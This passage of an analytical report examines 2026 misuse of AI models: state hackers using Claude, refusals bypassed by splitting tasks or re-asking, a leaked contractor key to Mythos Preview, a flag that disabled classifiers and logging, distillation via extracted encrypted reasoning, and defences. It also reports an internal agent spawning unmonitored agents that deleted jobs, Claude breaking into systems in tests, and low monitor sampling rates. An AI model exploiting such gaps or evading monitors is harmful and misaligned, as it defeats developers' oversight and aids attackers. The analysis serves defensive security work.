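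This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several cases, including the Russian one. Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July, so outsiders have a second source for part of the story.

A second group, GTG-10007, probably operated from the Chinese city of Changsha and targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company. The group took citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency and student data from an education company.

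The claimed uplift in this case was mostly in scale. AI agents searched security products and network equipment for zero-days around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public material, some of it from U.S. military websites. Anthropic calls this espionage and says the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't say the Chinese government directed the group.

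The third case is closer to domestic policing. Two Iranian units, which Anthropic is highly confident belonged to paramilitary and domestic security bodies, used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools. The tools included a fake web page for stealing national identity details and a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times app while collecting people's social media identities. Claude gave the units engineering skills and speed. Klein thinks AI is making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

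All three groups used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and the only misuse of them in the report was one distillation case.

### Misuse without a break-in

Graham told Congress that the September 2025 attackers had not infiltrated Anthropic, and nothing suggests that the three later groups did. All of them sent their requests to Claude through the company's servers, so they misused the model without bypassing API-only access.

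In the NIST draft's terms, this was unauthorized use. The hackers lied about who they were, and the Iranian units also broke Anthropic's rules on where it offers Claude. The hackers misused accounts instead of breaking the security around the model, so encrypting the weights or limiting how much data can leave the servers would not have stopped them. For Larkspur, the invented developer, attacks like these are part of the $10 million of yearly harm that remains even if nobody steals its model.

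### What the API gave Anthropic

Because the hackers used Claude on Anthropic's servers, they left a record. Staff could see whom the hackers had targeted, what Claude had done and much of what it had found, so they knew which organisations to warn. They could also close the accounts, improve their classifiers and pass technical details to other AI developers in case the group moved to another model.

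The record also helped with attribution. GTG-1002 mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, stopped at weekends and was inactive on a Chinese holiday. Anyone could imitate those hours, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Anthropic also relied on the network the group used to hide, which overlapped with that of earlier Chinese state hackers, and on the group's targets, which would have interested China's Ministry of State Security.

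### What monitoring missed

Monitoring didn't prevent the break-ins. Some criminals described in the 2026 report needed only two or three hours to get into a company and take its data, so an investigation that starts days later can limit further harm but can't prevent the first theft.

Claude's refusals were unreliable too. When an Iranian hacker openly asked for malicious tools, Claude refused nine times out of ten. It refused less consistently when the hacker split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. In one Chinese surveillance case, the user got past a refusal by asking again.

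A ban also leaves in place whatever the attackers have already built. A consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to design a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses AI models on the agency's own servers, so it kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant.

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. One Chinese defence researcher, who was designing software for attacking air defences, ran a private model alongside Claude. Hackers could do the same and keep the most revealing work on the private model, so that Anthropic would see only ordinary programming.

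Attackers can also hide behind someone else's account. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, mixing malicious requests with those of the keys' owners. The access was unauthorized, but the requests still went through Anthropic's servers. A state could do the same, and anyone tracing the requests would first be led to an innocent customer.

It is hard to know how many operations Anthropic never noticed. It learned of two influence campaigns in the 2026 report through tips, one from investigators who track Russia's Wagner Group and the other from OpenAI. Without those tips, it might have missed both for much longer. The finding that nobody used Fable or Mythos for malicious hacking is also limited to what Anthropic detected.

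A developer could estimate how many operations it misses by paying testers to run mock ones through ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught six out of ten, the total number of similar real operations would be roughly 1.7 times the number it had detected. But a high detection rate for familiar techniques wouldn't show how well the team would do against a state using new ones.

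### Why a state might still want the weights

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build something in private. Saade suspects they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but the hackers went to a lot of trouble to hide. Graham's simpler explanation is that they used Claude because American models were the best available.

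If so, stolen weights would give a state the same quality without anyone watching. A spy agency that works through an API sends a foreign company its list of targets, along with any stolen data it asks the model to sort. The Changsha group took a similar risk with its zero-days, because an AI developer that sees one in its logs can report it to the software's maker to fix.

Refusals are another reason. Splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks to avoid them takes effort and may produce worse results because the model never sees the whole job. With an unguarded copy of a model like Fable 5, the agency could describe the whole job openly and use the model's full hacking abilities.

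The risk of losing access matters most in long operations. If a developer has a 5% chance each day of catching an operation, it will catch about half of such operations within two weeks, 79% within a month and nearly all within a year. An account may be good enough for a short operation, but an agency that wants to stay in a network for years would have to keep replacing its accounts, unless it ran the model on its own servers, where nobody could cut off its access.

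Graham warned Congress that attacks would be much harder to detect if China had equally capable models of its own. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who also testified, said the United States would lose the ability to put safeguards on those models. Both were discussing exports of AI chips, but the theft of model weights could have the same effect sooner.

Accounts still have advantages over stolen weights. Based on RAND's description of an OC4 operation, stealing weights might take 100 people and a year, and the thief then needs servers and engineers to run the model. An account is cheap and easy to replace. A state might therefore use accounts for work it is willing to have exposed and save a stolen model for its most sensitive targets. It could also run an open-weight model privately, if it can accept one some months behind.

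Some attackers already want more than the models on sale. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. A developer that finds state hackers among its customers shouldn't assume they have given up on stealing its model weights.

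## The contractor API key that opened Mythos Preview in 2026

In the spring of 2026, a few contractors had access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks through an API key they should not have had. They did not copy the weights or need a jailbreak. Mythos Preview was the predecessor of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

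### How the contractors got in

The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, outside firms whose staff use a data collection platform to write questions for a model and rate its answers. The developer can then use the ratings in training. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the contractors exploited a flaw in one of these platforms to get the key, then used it to run models outside their assigned work.

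The path stayed open for several weeks. According to The Next Web, Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of those weeks, and the model ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology answers. Anthropic learned of the problem in April from an outside tip. Staff contained it within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day. Nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or broken into Anthropic's core networks.

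Anthropic responded quickly, ninety minutes after learning of the problem, but the model was exposed for two weeks, more than 200 times as long. Only earlier detection would have made much difference.

Bloomberg had probably reported the incident already. On 21 April, its *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who had used Mythos regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The month, model and route match the August disclosure. But Bloomberg described forum members and Anthropic described contractors, so the two groups may have overlapped only partly.

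*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, noted that the forum group had used ordinary, well-known techniques, and advised companies to scrutinise their AI vendors more closely. Lindner, a commentator, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" as Anthropic gave more people access. If each of 1,000 people has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 63%. This reasoning applies even more to vendors than to the selected organisations.

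### A separate gap in the classifiers

Anthropic's other failure on the same platforms involved far more people but no stolen key. Its biology classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, during which about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with Claude.

Contractors got unfiltered answers because their requests carried a flag meant only for Anthropic's internal use. The flag, a marker attached to each request, turned off all blocking. It also turned off logging, so no alert reached a reviewer who might have questioned the contractors' access.

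| | Contractor key | Missing classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | A few contractors | About 50,000 contractors |
| Duration | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview | Eleven months |
| Permission | None for the models they reached | Yes, for their assigned work |
| Cause | A flaw in a data collection platform | A flag meant for internal use |
| What failed | The limits on who could use which model, and the biology classifiers | The biology classifiers and the logging of their alerts |

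In the NIST draft's terms, the contractors with the key had unauthorized access. The other 50,000 had legitimate access, but asking for help with a weapon would have been unauthorized use. Both problems ended in April 2026, so the investigation of the key may have led staff to the missing classifiers.

### An interface without its safeguards

In both cases, the model stayed on servers Anthropic controlled and people reached it by sending requests, so API-only access held in that narrow sense. But the risk assessment also assumed that classifiers checked the requests and that Anthropic knew who was sending them, and at least one of those assumptions was false on these platforms.

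Exempting some users from the classifiers was reasonable in itself, because biologists and safety testers may need unrestricted models. Anthropic's safeguards plan of May 2025 already allowed such exemptions. But there were more than a hundred times as many contractors as the few hundred exempt people Anthropic had counted in February 2026.

According to *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's unofficial digest of Anthropic's documentation for the model, Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, which means it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic still called the risk "very low but not negligible", partly because of its classifiers and its controls on who was exempt from them, but the contractors with the key had got past both.

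The restricted list of users was even more important for hacking. Anthropic was keeping the model off general release until it had better safeguards, so anyone who bypassed the list bypassed the main protection against the model's use in cyberattacks.

A broken interface does less damage than stolen weights because the developer can repair it. Larkspur, the invented developer, expected a hacking group to cause $10 million of extra harm a year through the guarded API and $100 million with an unguarded copy. If the group instead had an unguarded path for one month, and harm was spread evenly over the year, the total would be

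10 × 11/12 + 100 × 1/12 = $17.5 million

That is well below the cost of a theft, but it is three-quarters of the difference between Larkspur's original estimate and its $20 million limit. A developer that estimates only the chance of theft would miss this harm.

### What the records could and couldn't show

Anthropic reviewed the logs of how people had used the key, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of the model. It concluded that the risk was low, and Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on biological weapons.

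The classifier gap was harder to investigate because there were no alerts to look up. But Anthropic still had the conversations, and it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all of the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

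This is fairly good evidence that ordinary contractors weren't building weapons. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, because their job gave them an excuse to ask dangerous questions. If 19 of their 378 transcripts (5%) had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about a fifth of the time. Anthropic could have removed most of this doubt by reading the other 348 transcripts.

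Anthropic also argues that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, while real help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so one of them could have spread a project over many short conversations. Mowshowitz objects that someone who already has most of what they need may be stuck on a single problem, and one good answer could be enough.

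### The revised risk rating

Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February 2026 as "low" instead of "very low". It explains that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The correction must concern the missing classifiers rather than the key, since the contractors couldn't have reached Mythos Preview before it existed.

Raising the rating is consistent with finding no misuse, because the risk can have been higher than Anthropic thought even if no misuse occurred. Anthropic admits that many of its vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". It gives no figures for "low" and "very low", so outsiders can't tell how much the estimate rose.

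Fixing the two known problems was much easier than finding out whether there are others. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed the path the key had opened and fixed the classifier gap. But Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and is troubled that such mistakes last so long and affect so many people. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance they had bypassed them instead.

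The August report contains other evidence that Anthropic monitors its internal interfaces too little. One employee, whose AI use the company didn't log, gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started others, which also ran unmonitored, and staff noticed only because one of these agents deleted many jobs.

Even where monitoring exists, it can cover only a small share of traffic. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads both requests and answers, samples a quarter of the potentially risky actions by common coding agents but 0.2% of other internal API traffic in which a model uses tools. At the lower rate, someone who sends 100 requests has an 82% chance that the monitor reads none of them. The monitor is meant to catch misbehaving models, but the low sampling rate could also help a person misusing an internal interface avoid detection.

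Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes wider internal monitoring and planned controls on internal use of the company's models. These changes were a response to incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, but they could also help protect the models against people who find an unguarded way to access them.

Two cheap precautions would address the contractor failures more directly. A developer could list every interface that reaches its models, much as the European code requires a register of every place that holds the weights. Every day, it could send a harmless test request through each interface to check that the classifiers trigger, which might have revealed the missing classifiers within a day instead of eleven months. The developer could also make each vendor's key work only from that vendor's systems and only for the models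 in its contract, so a contractor who extracted the key would gain very little.

The security blogger who reviewed the August report considers the eleven-month gap serious whatever its outcome, because the same flag disabled both the safeguard and the alarm. Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such reports therefore doesn't show that other companies' vendors are better controlled.

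### What a state could have done with the same path

There is no public evidence that a state used the contractors' path, so any account of what one could have done is inference.

An attacker could probably have got in easily. Anthropic writes that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. RAND's experts thought only states could realistically place a candidate inside a company, but they were considering the company's own staff, and a temporary job rating answers takes much less time to get. A state could also have bribed an existing contractor or found the flaw in the platform itself.

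An intelligence service might also have kept its access for longer. Anthropic learned of the contractors from a tip, so someone outside the company knew about them. An intelligence service would have told as few people as possible and might have paced its requests to look like normal work.

The state would probably have gained the most from those weeks with Mythos Preview by searching for zero-days in software that its targets use. Revoking the key would have ended the search, but the state would have kept every flaw it had found. The absence of biology classifiers would have mattered less to a government with its own virologists, at least for known weapons.

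Access through the key also had limits for a spy. Every request went to Anthropic's servers, so anyone who checked the logs could have seen which software the state was studying. The key didn't give access to the weights, so a state that wanted them would still have had to break into better-protected systems.

Lindner told Fortune that America's adversaries probably already had access to Mythos. If a casual group could get in, a state could have too, but that doesn't show that one did. Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in the hacking cases it reviewed for December 2025 to August 2026. That is some evidence against Lindner's view, although the company had failed to notice the contractors.

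Mowshowitz worries mainly that someone could have used the key for distillation. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that uses about 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in the model trained on them. A simple program with a working key could easily collect 10,000 transcripts in two weeks, at about 30 an hour.

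## Distillation campaigns against American models

A rival can collect Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, without a contractor's key. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used thousands of such accounts for over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, and fed the results into Alibaba's Qwen models.

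### How a rival learns from an API

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software. It collects 100,000 descriptions of bugs, sends each one to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the replies. It tries out the suggested fixes, discards those that fail and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. The student has to predict each token of the saved replies, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty:

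penalty = sum over all tokens of log₂(1 ÷ probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

A token adds 1 to the penalty if the student gave it a 50% chance, and 6.6 if the student gave it a 1% chance. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even about bugs that weren't in the collection.

Distillation originally trained a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says today's version is better described as synthetic data, because the student usually learns only from text returned by an API. The student therefore learns less from each reply, so a rival needs more of them.

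Developers can also use a teacher model without training the student to imitate it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from training data or to grade a student's attempts at hard problems. Anthropic says the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) used Claude as a judge.

Distillation can give a rival skill at the tasks it asks the model about and some general reasoning ability, but not the model's weights. The rival still needs chips and a decent model to start from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, says the result depends partly on how many replies the rival can collect and how much computing power it has.

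### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Current models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer, producing a record called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, from which a student model can learn almost nothing about how to solve the next one. The trace may run to thousands of tokens and show which approach the original model tried, where it went wrong and how it found the error.

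OpenAI tested student models on coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, and that this held after some further reinforcement learning.

Developers therefore hide the traces, but a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. The API gives the customer's software an encrypted trace or a reference to one, and the software sends it back with the next message. This lets the model use the trace without revealing it to the customer.

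In July 2026, attackers exploited this by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation with an OpenAI model into another and asking the model to write it out in plain text, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers, used much the same method on Claude.

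In October, the security firm Xint disclosed what it called "compaction smuggling," another way to extract raw traces from OpenAI's API (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Compaction condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that the flaw let the researchers move traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper. The disclosure does not show that any rival used the flaw.

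### The advisory of 8 September 2026

A joint warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

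The companies can't sign up directly, because Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to the advisory, they get access through several routes, including cloud providers and a grey market of proxy services called transfer stations. A transfer station opens or buys many accounts and resells access to them, so the American developer sees the station's account and internet address instead of the real customer's.

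Reselling model access through transfer stations is an established trade. CNAS found that free software handles the accounts and billing, that many of the servers are in Hong Kong and Singapore, and that the leading reseller of Claude access has made more than 50,000 sales. One operator lists the cost of banned accounts as a business expense. Most customers may only want help with code or translation, and their requests make a distillation campaign harder to spot. But a transfer station can't hide the prompts from the model's provider, because the model has to process them.

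The agencies recommend three responses:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately reaches its limit;
- subtly alter the answers to suspected distillation requests, so that they are less useful for training;
- share intelligence between model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests to them.

### How much the companies collected

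Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The periods differ, so the last column shows a daily average:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
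| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic's first disclosure, in February, had covered 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. CNAS cites an estimate that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. With the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the part of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate worked examples. Many of the exchanges may have been repetitive or useless, so the amount of good training data was probably much smaller.

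Some of the traffic came from people who thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and saved exchanges for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought conversations from data vendors.

### Dates that don't fit

The advisory says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025". The original V3 came out in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, when only some of the GPT-4 models on the list existed. But DeepSeek kept the names for later versions:

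| Model on the advisory's list | Came out | Next R1 or V3 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

DeepSeek could have distilled most of the listed models into the later versions, though the timing is sometimes tight. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before the updated R1, so it was more plausibly used to train a later V3. But the list still conflicts with the stated period. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so nobody could have distilled them by mid-2025. Either the period should have been longer or the list includes models DeepSeek didn't use.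 The agencies should have specified versions, because a reader who takes "R1" to mean the January release will misunderstand how DeepSeek built it.

The advisory's account of Moonshot has a similar problem. It says the company used a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 and outside testers had K3 in July, so Moonshot had at most a few weeks to collect the data and train on it, and Anthropic suspended access for part of that time. That may be enough for a last round of training. But Anthropic's report says Moonshot sent most of its relayed requests to Opus models, and doesn't describe Moonshot distilling Fable. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model.

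These errors undermine the advisory's details more than its main claim. Anthropic describes specific methods and reports how many accounts were involved, and OpenAI independently describes the same trick with encrypted reasoning. Still, most of the evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders can't inspect their logs. Johnson notes that OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of its July attackers to Moonshot without publishing technical evidence.

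It is even harder to show how much distillation helped. According to CNAS, a proper test would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. CNAS argues that the companies would be making a remarkable mistake if the campaigns weren't helping. That is a good reason to think distillation helps them, but it doesn't show that distillation is central to their work. Chinese models' strength in coding and science could come from distillation or from a decision to devote scarce computing power to the most profitable skills.

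### Whether the Chinese government is behind it

"Likely awareness" is a much weaker claim than saying the state directed or paid for the campaigns, so the advisory doesn't establish that they are state-backed attacks. Awareness is plausible, since CNAS reports that some transfer-station traffic crosses the networks of the state-linked carriers China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese law also requires organisations to cooperate with the security services.

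Other evidence makes close government direction less likely. Anthropic says the requests that Moonshot secretly relayed included surveillance footage from a user Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Some of the cameras stood outside military facilities. DeepSeek relayed work on a police surveillance system. A government directing these campaigns would presumably have tried to stop such material from reaching an American company. The Chinese government may still know about distillation in general without knowing about the relaying.

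A government could benefit even from distillation it did not direct. CNAS says China's security apparatus already uses models from DeepSeek and others, so a company that distils for commercial reasons may still improve a model that the military later adopts.

### The replies

China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to its own technology, according to the Associated Press's *China hits back at U.S. claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, adds that the advisory gave no evidence.

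The six companies don't appear to have answered the advisory in any detail. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but Johnson's article doesn't include a reply.

The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. OpenAI has sold tools for it, and the advisory itself calls it legitimate. The ministry also says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, but the two cases aren't equivalent, because many of those models are open-weight and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation.

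A better defence is that distillation is a contract dispute, because the customer paid for answers and then used them in a way the terms forbid. The developer can close the account or sue. That argument works for a company that signs up under its own name, but not for one that uses stolen credit cards and false identities, which CNAS thinks could amount to wire fraud or break American computer crime law. Secretly sending customers' conversations to another company would be wrong even if distillation were legal.

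### Unauthorized access or unauthorized use

Under the NIST draft, whether a rival had unauthorized access depends on how it got the material. Someone who uses a stolen API key has unauthorized access. On the most natural reading, so does someone who extracts encrypted reasoning, because no customer had permission to read it and it helps to rebuild the model. The attackers in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defeated the protection by getting the model to read the encrypted reasoning for them, though the report stresses that they didn't break the encryption or get into a database.

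Collecting ordinary answers through an account is unauthorized use, even if the customer lied to get the account. The state-linked hackers who misused Claude lied in the same way. CNAS prefers a broader definition of unauthorized access that includes getting around identity or location checks. Alibaba's operators added an instruction that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible reply, which is closer to a jailbreak than to a break-in. Most of the exchanges Anthropic counted therefore look like unauthorized use, with some unauthorized access among them.

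A developer's defences shouldn't depend on whether distillation is labelled unauthorized use or unauthorized access. The NIST draft lists attempts to extract a model through its answers among the threats that security should prevent, whatever kind of account the attacker has. Enough unauthorized use can also lead to the outcome a developer fears from unauthorized access, a capable model running outside its control.

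### Whether the copy is dangerous

A distilled model has none of the teacher's server-side safeguards. It may learn to refuse some requests if the saved replies include refusals, but the rival can delete those replies before training. In April 2026, the White House warned that distillation can remove guardrails and produce models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

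Anthropic says it found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with almost any task. But Anthropic didn't say in its September report which models it tested or how large the effect was, so outsiders can't tell whether a distilled model would reach a dangerous level of ability.

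The finished Chinese models provide only indirect evidence of distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, but that reflects how Z.ai trained it and doesn't show where its abilities came from. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking in July, so if Moonshot did distil Fable 5, K3 didn't match it.

Safeguards on the API can also limit what a rival learns. Zhipu tried to collect examples of Fable 5's hacking skills, but gave up after Anthropic's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Fable 5's API safeguards wouldn't have hindered a thief who had its weights. The episode also shows that one developer's strict classifiers may only push rivals to another developer's models.

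Even a poor copy of a model can add risk. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, expected its safeguards to prevent 90% of the harm a gang could do through the API. If harm rises in proportion to ability, an unguarded copy with more than 10% of the model's useful ability would let the gang do more harm than the guarded original. The copy adds less risk if the gang can already download an equally capable model.

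### Defences and what honest users pay for them

#### Detection

Heavy use is the easiest sign of distillation to spot. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 relayed requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A volume limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would also catch ordinary customers.

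Anthropic looks for links between accounts, uses classifiers trained to recognise extraction, and can ask customers it suspects to verify their identity. An identity check is a small nuisance for most honest users, but it is harder on people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. A wrongful ban is worse, though the customer at least knows about it and can appeal.

#### Altered answers

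If a firm alters its answers instead of banning an attacker's account, the attacker may not realise they have been caught and so may not open another one. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want firms to do this only for requests that are very likely malicious, and without telling the user.

Even a good detector will flag many honest users if few accounts are malicious. Suppose 15,000 of 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 13,500 distillers and about 10,000 honest users, who would then get slightly wrong code or medical information with no way of knowing.

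Altered answers could also reach people outside the campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed Claude's replies to their own customers, who would have received any deliberate errors too. According to the advisory, the companies already check the quality of the answers they collect, so the most careful distillers may be the least affected. The harm to bystanders seems to outweigh the benefit, at least for answers that people might act on. Refusing the request or sending it to a weaker model would be safer, provided the developer tells the user.

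#### Hidden reasoning

Among defenses against distillation, hiding a model's reasoning has the best published results. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now discards a saved reasoning trace if anyone edits the messages before it, and checks for leaked reasoning in the instructions a model sends to other software.

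A low average success rate doesn't stop a patient attacker. Anthropic describes a company that tried over 12,000 extraction techniques, one request each, and then used the successful ones on a large scale. If 0.2% of such techniques worked, the attacker would have about 24 to use until the developer blocked them.

O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see when an AI agent is going wrong. Without it, a faulty agent may run for longer before anyone stops it. Summaries reduce this safety risk only if they include the warning signs. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which is no longer possible around saved reasoning in its newest models. A fair compromise would be to let verified customers inspect full traces under supervision, though each customer given this access would be another target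 for account theft.

#### Shared intelligence

A campaign spread over several providers may look small to each of them. Providers would see more of it if they shared account details and patterns, and OpenAI has shared information about the July attack against it with the Frontier Model Forum. CNAS explains that companies hesitate to share because of competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers. Some cloud providers also promise not to show developers what customers write.

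CNAS proposes sharing hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so that companies can recognise a match without exchanging the text. This would protect privacy fairly well, but attackers could avoid exact matches by changing a few words. Sharing also means that a customer wrongly flagged by one company may lose access to all the companies' models.

#### Results so far

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. That would be a large improvement, but the campaigns were very large. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 15 million, nearly as many as all three companies in the February disclosure made together. Even a hundredth would contain at least twice as many tokens as R1's worked examples are estimated to contain. The remaining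 data may also be of lower quality. Anthropic can't directly count what it fails to detect.

These defences are least effective against conversations that have already left the developer's servers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to harvest users' exchanges with American models. A developer can ban such a service after finding it, but can't take back the transcripts already collected.

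Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that technical defences haven't been enough and proposes export controls and sanctions. CNAS would start with the proxy operators, then target the AI companies if they didn't stop. Sanctions could make large campaigns more expensive without making answers worse for honest users. But they would require more reliable evidence than the September advisory provides, and China has already promised to retaliate.
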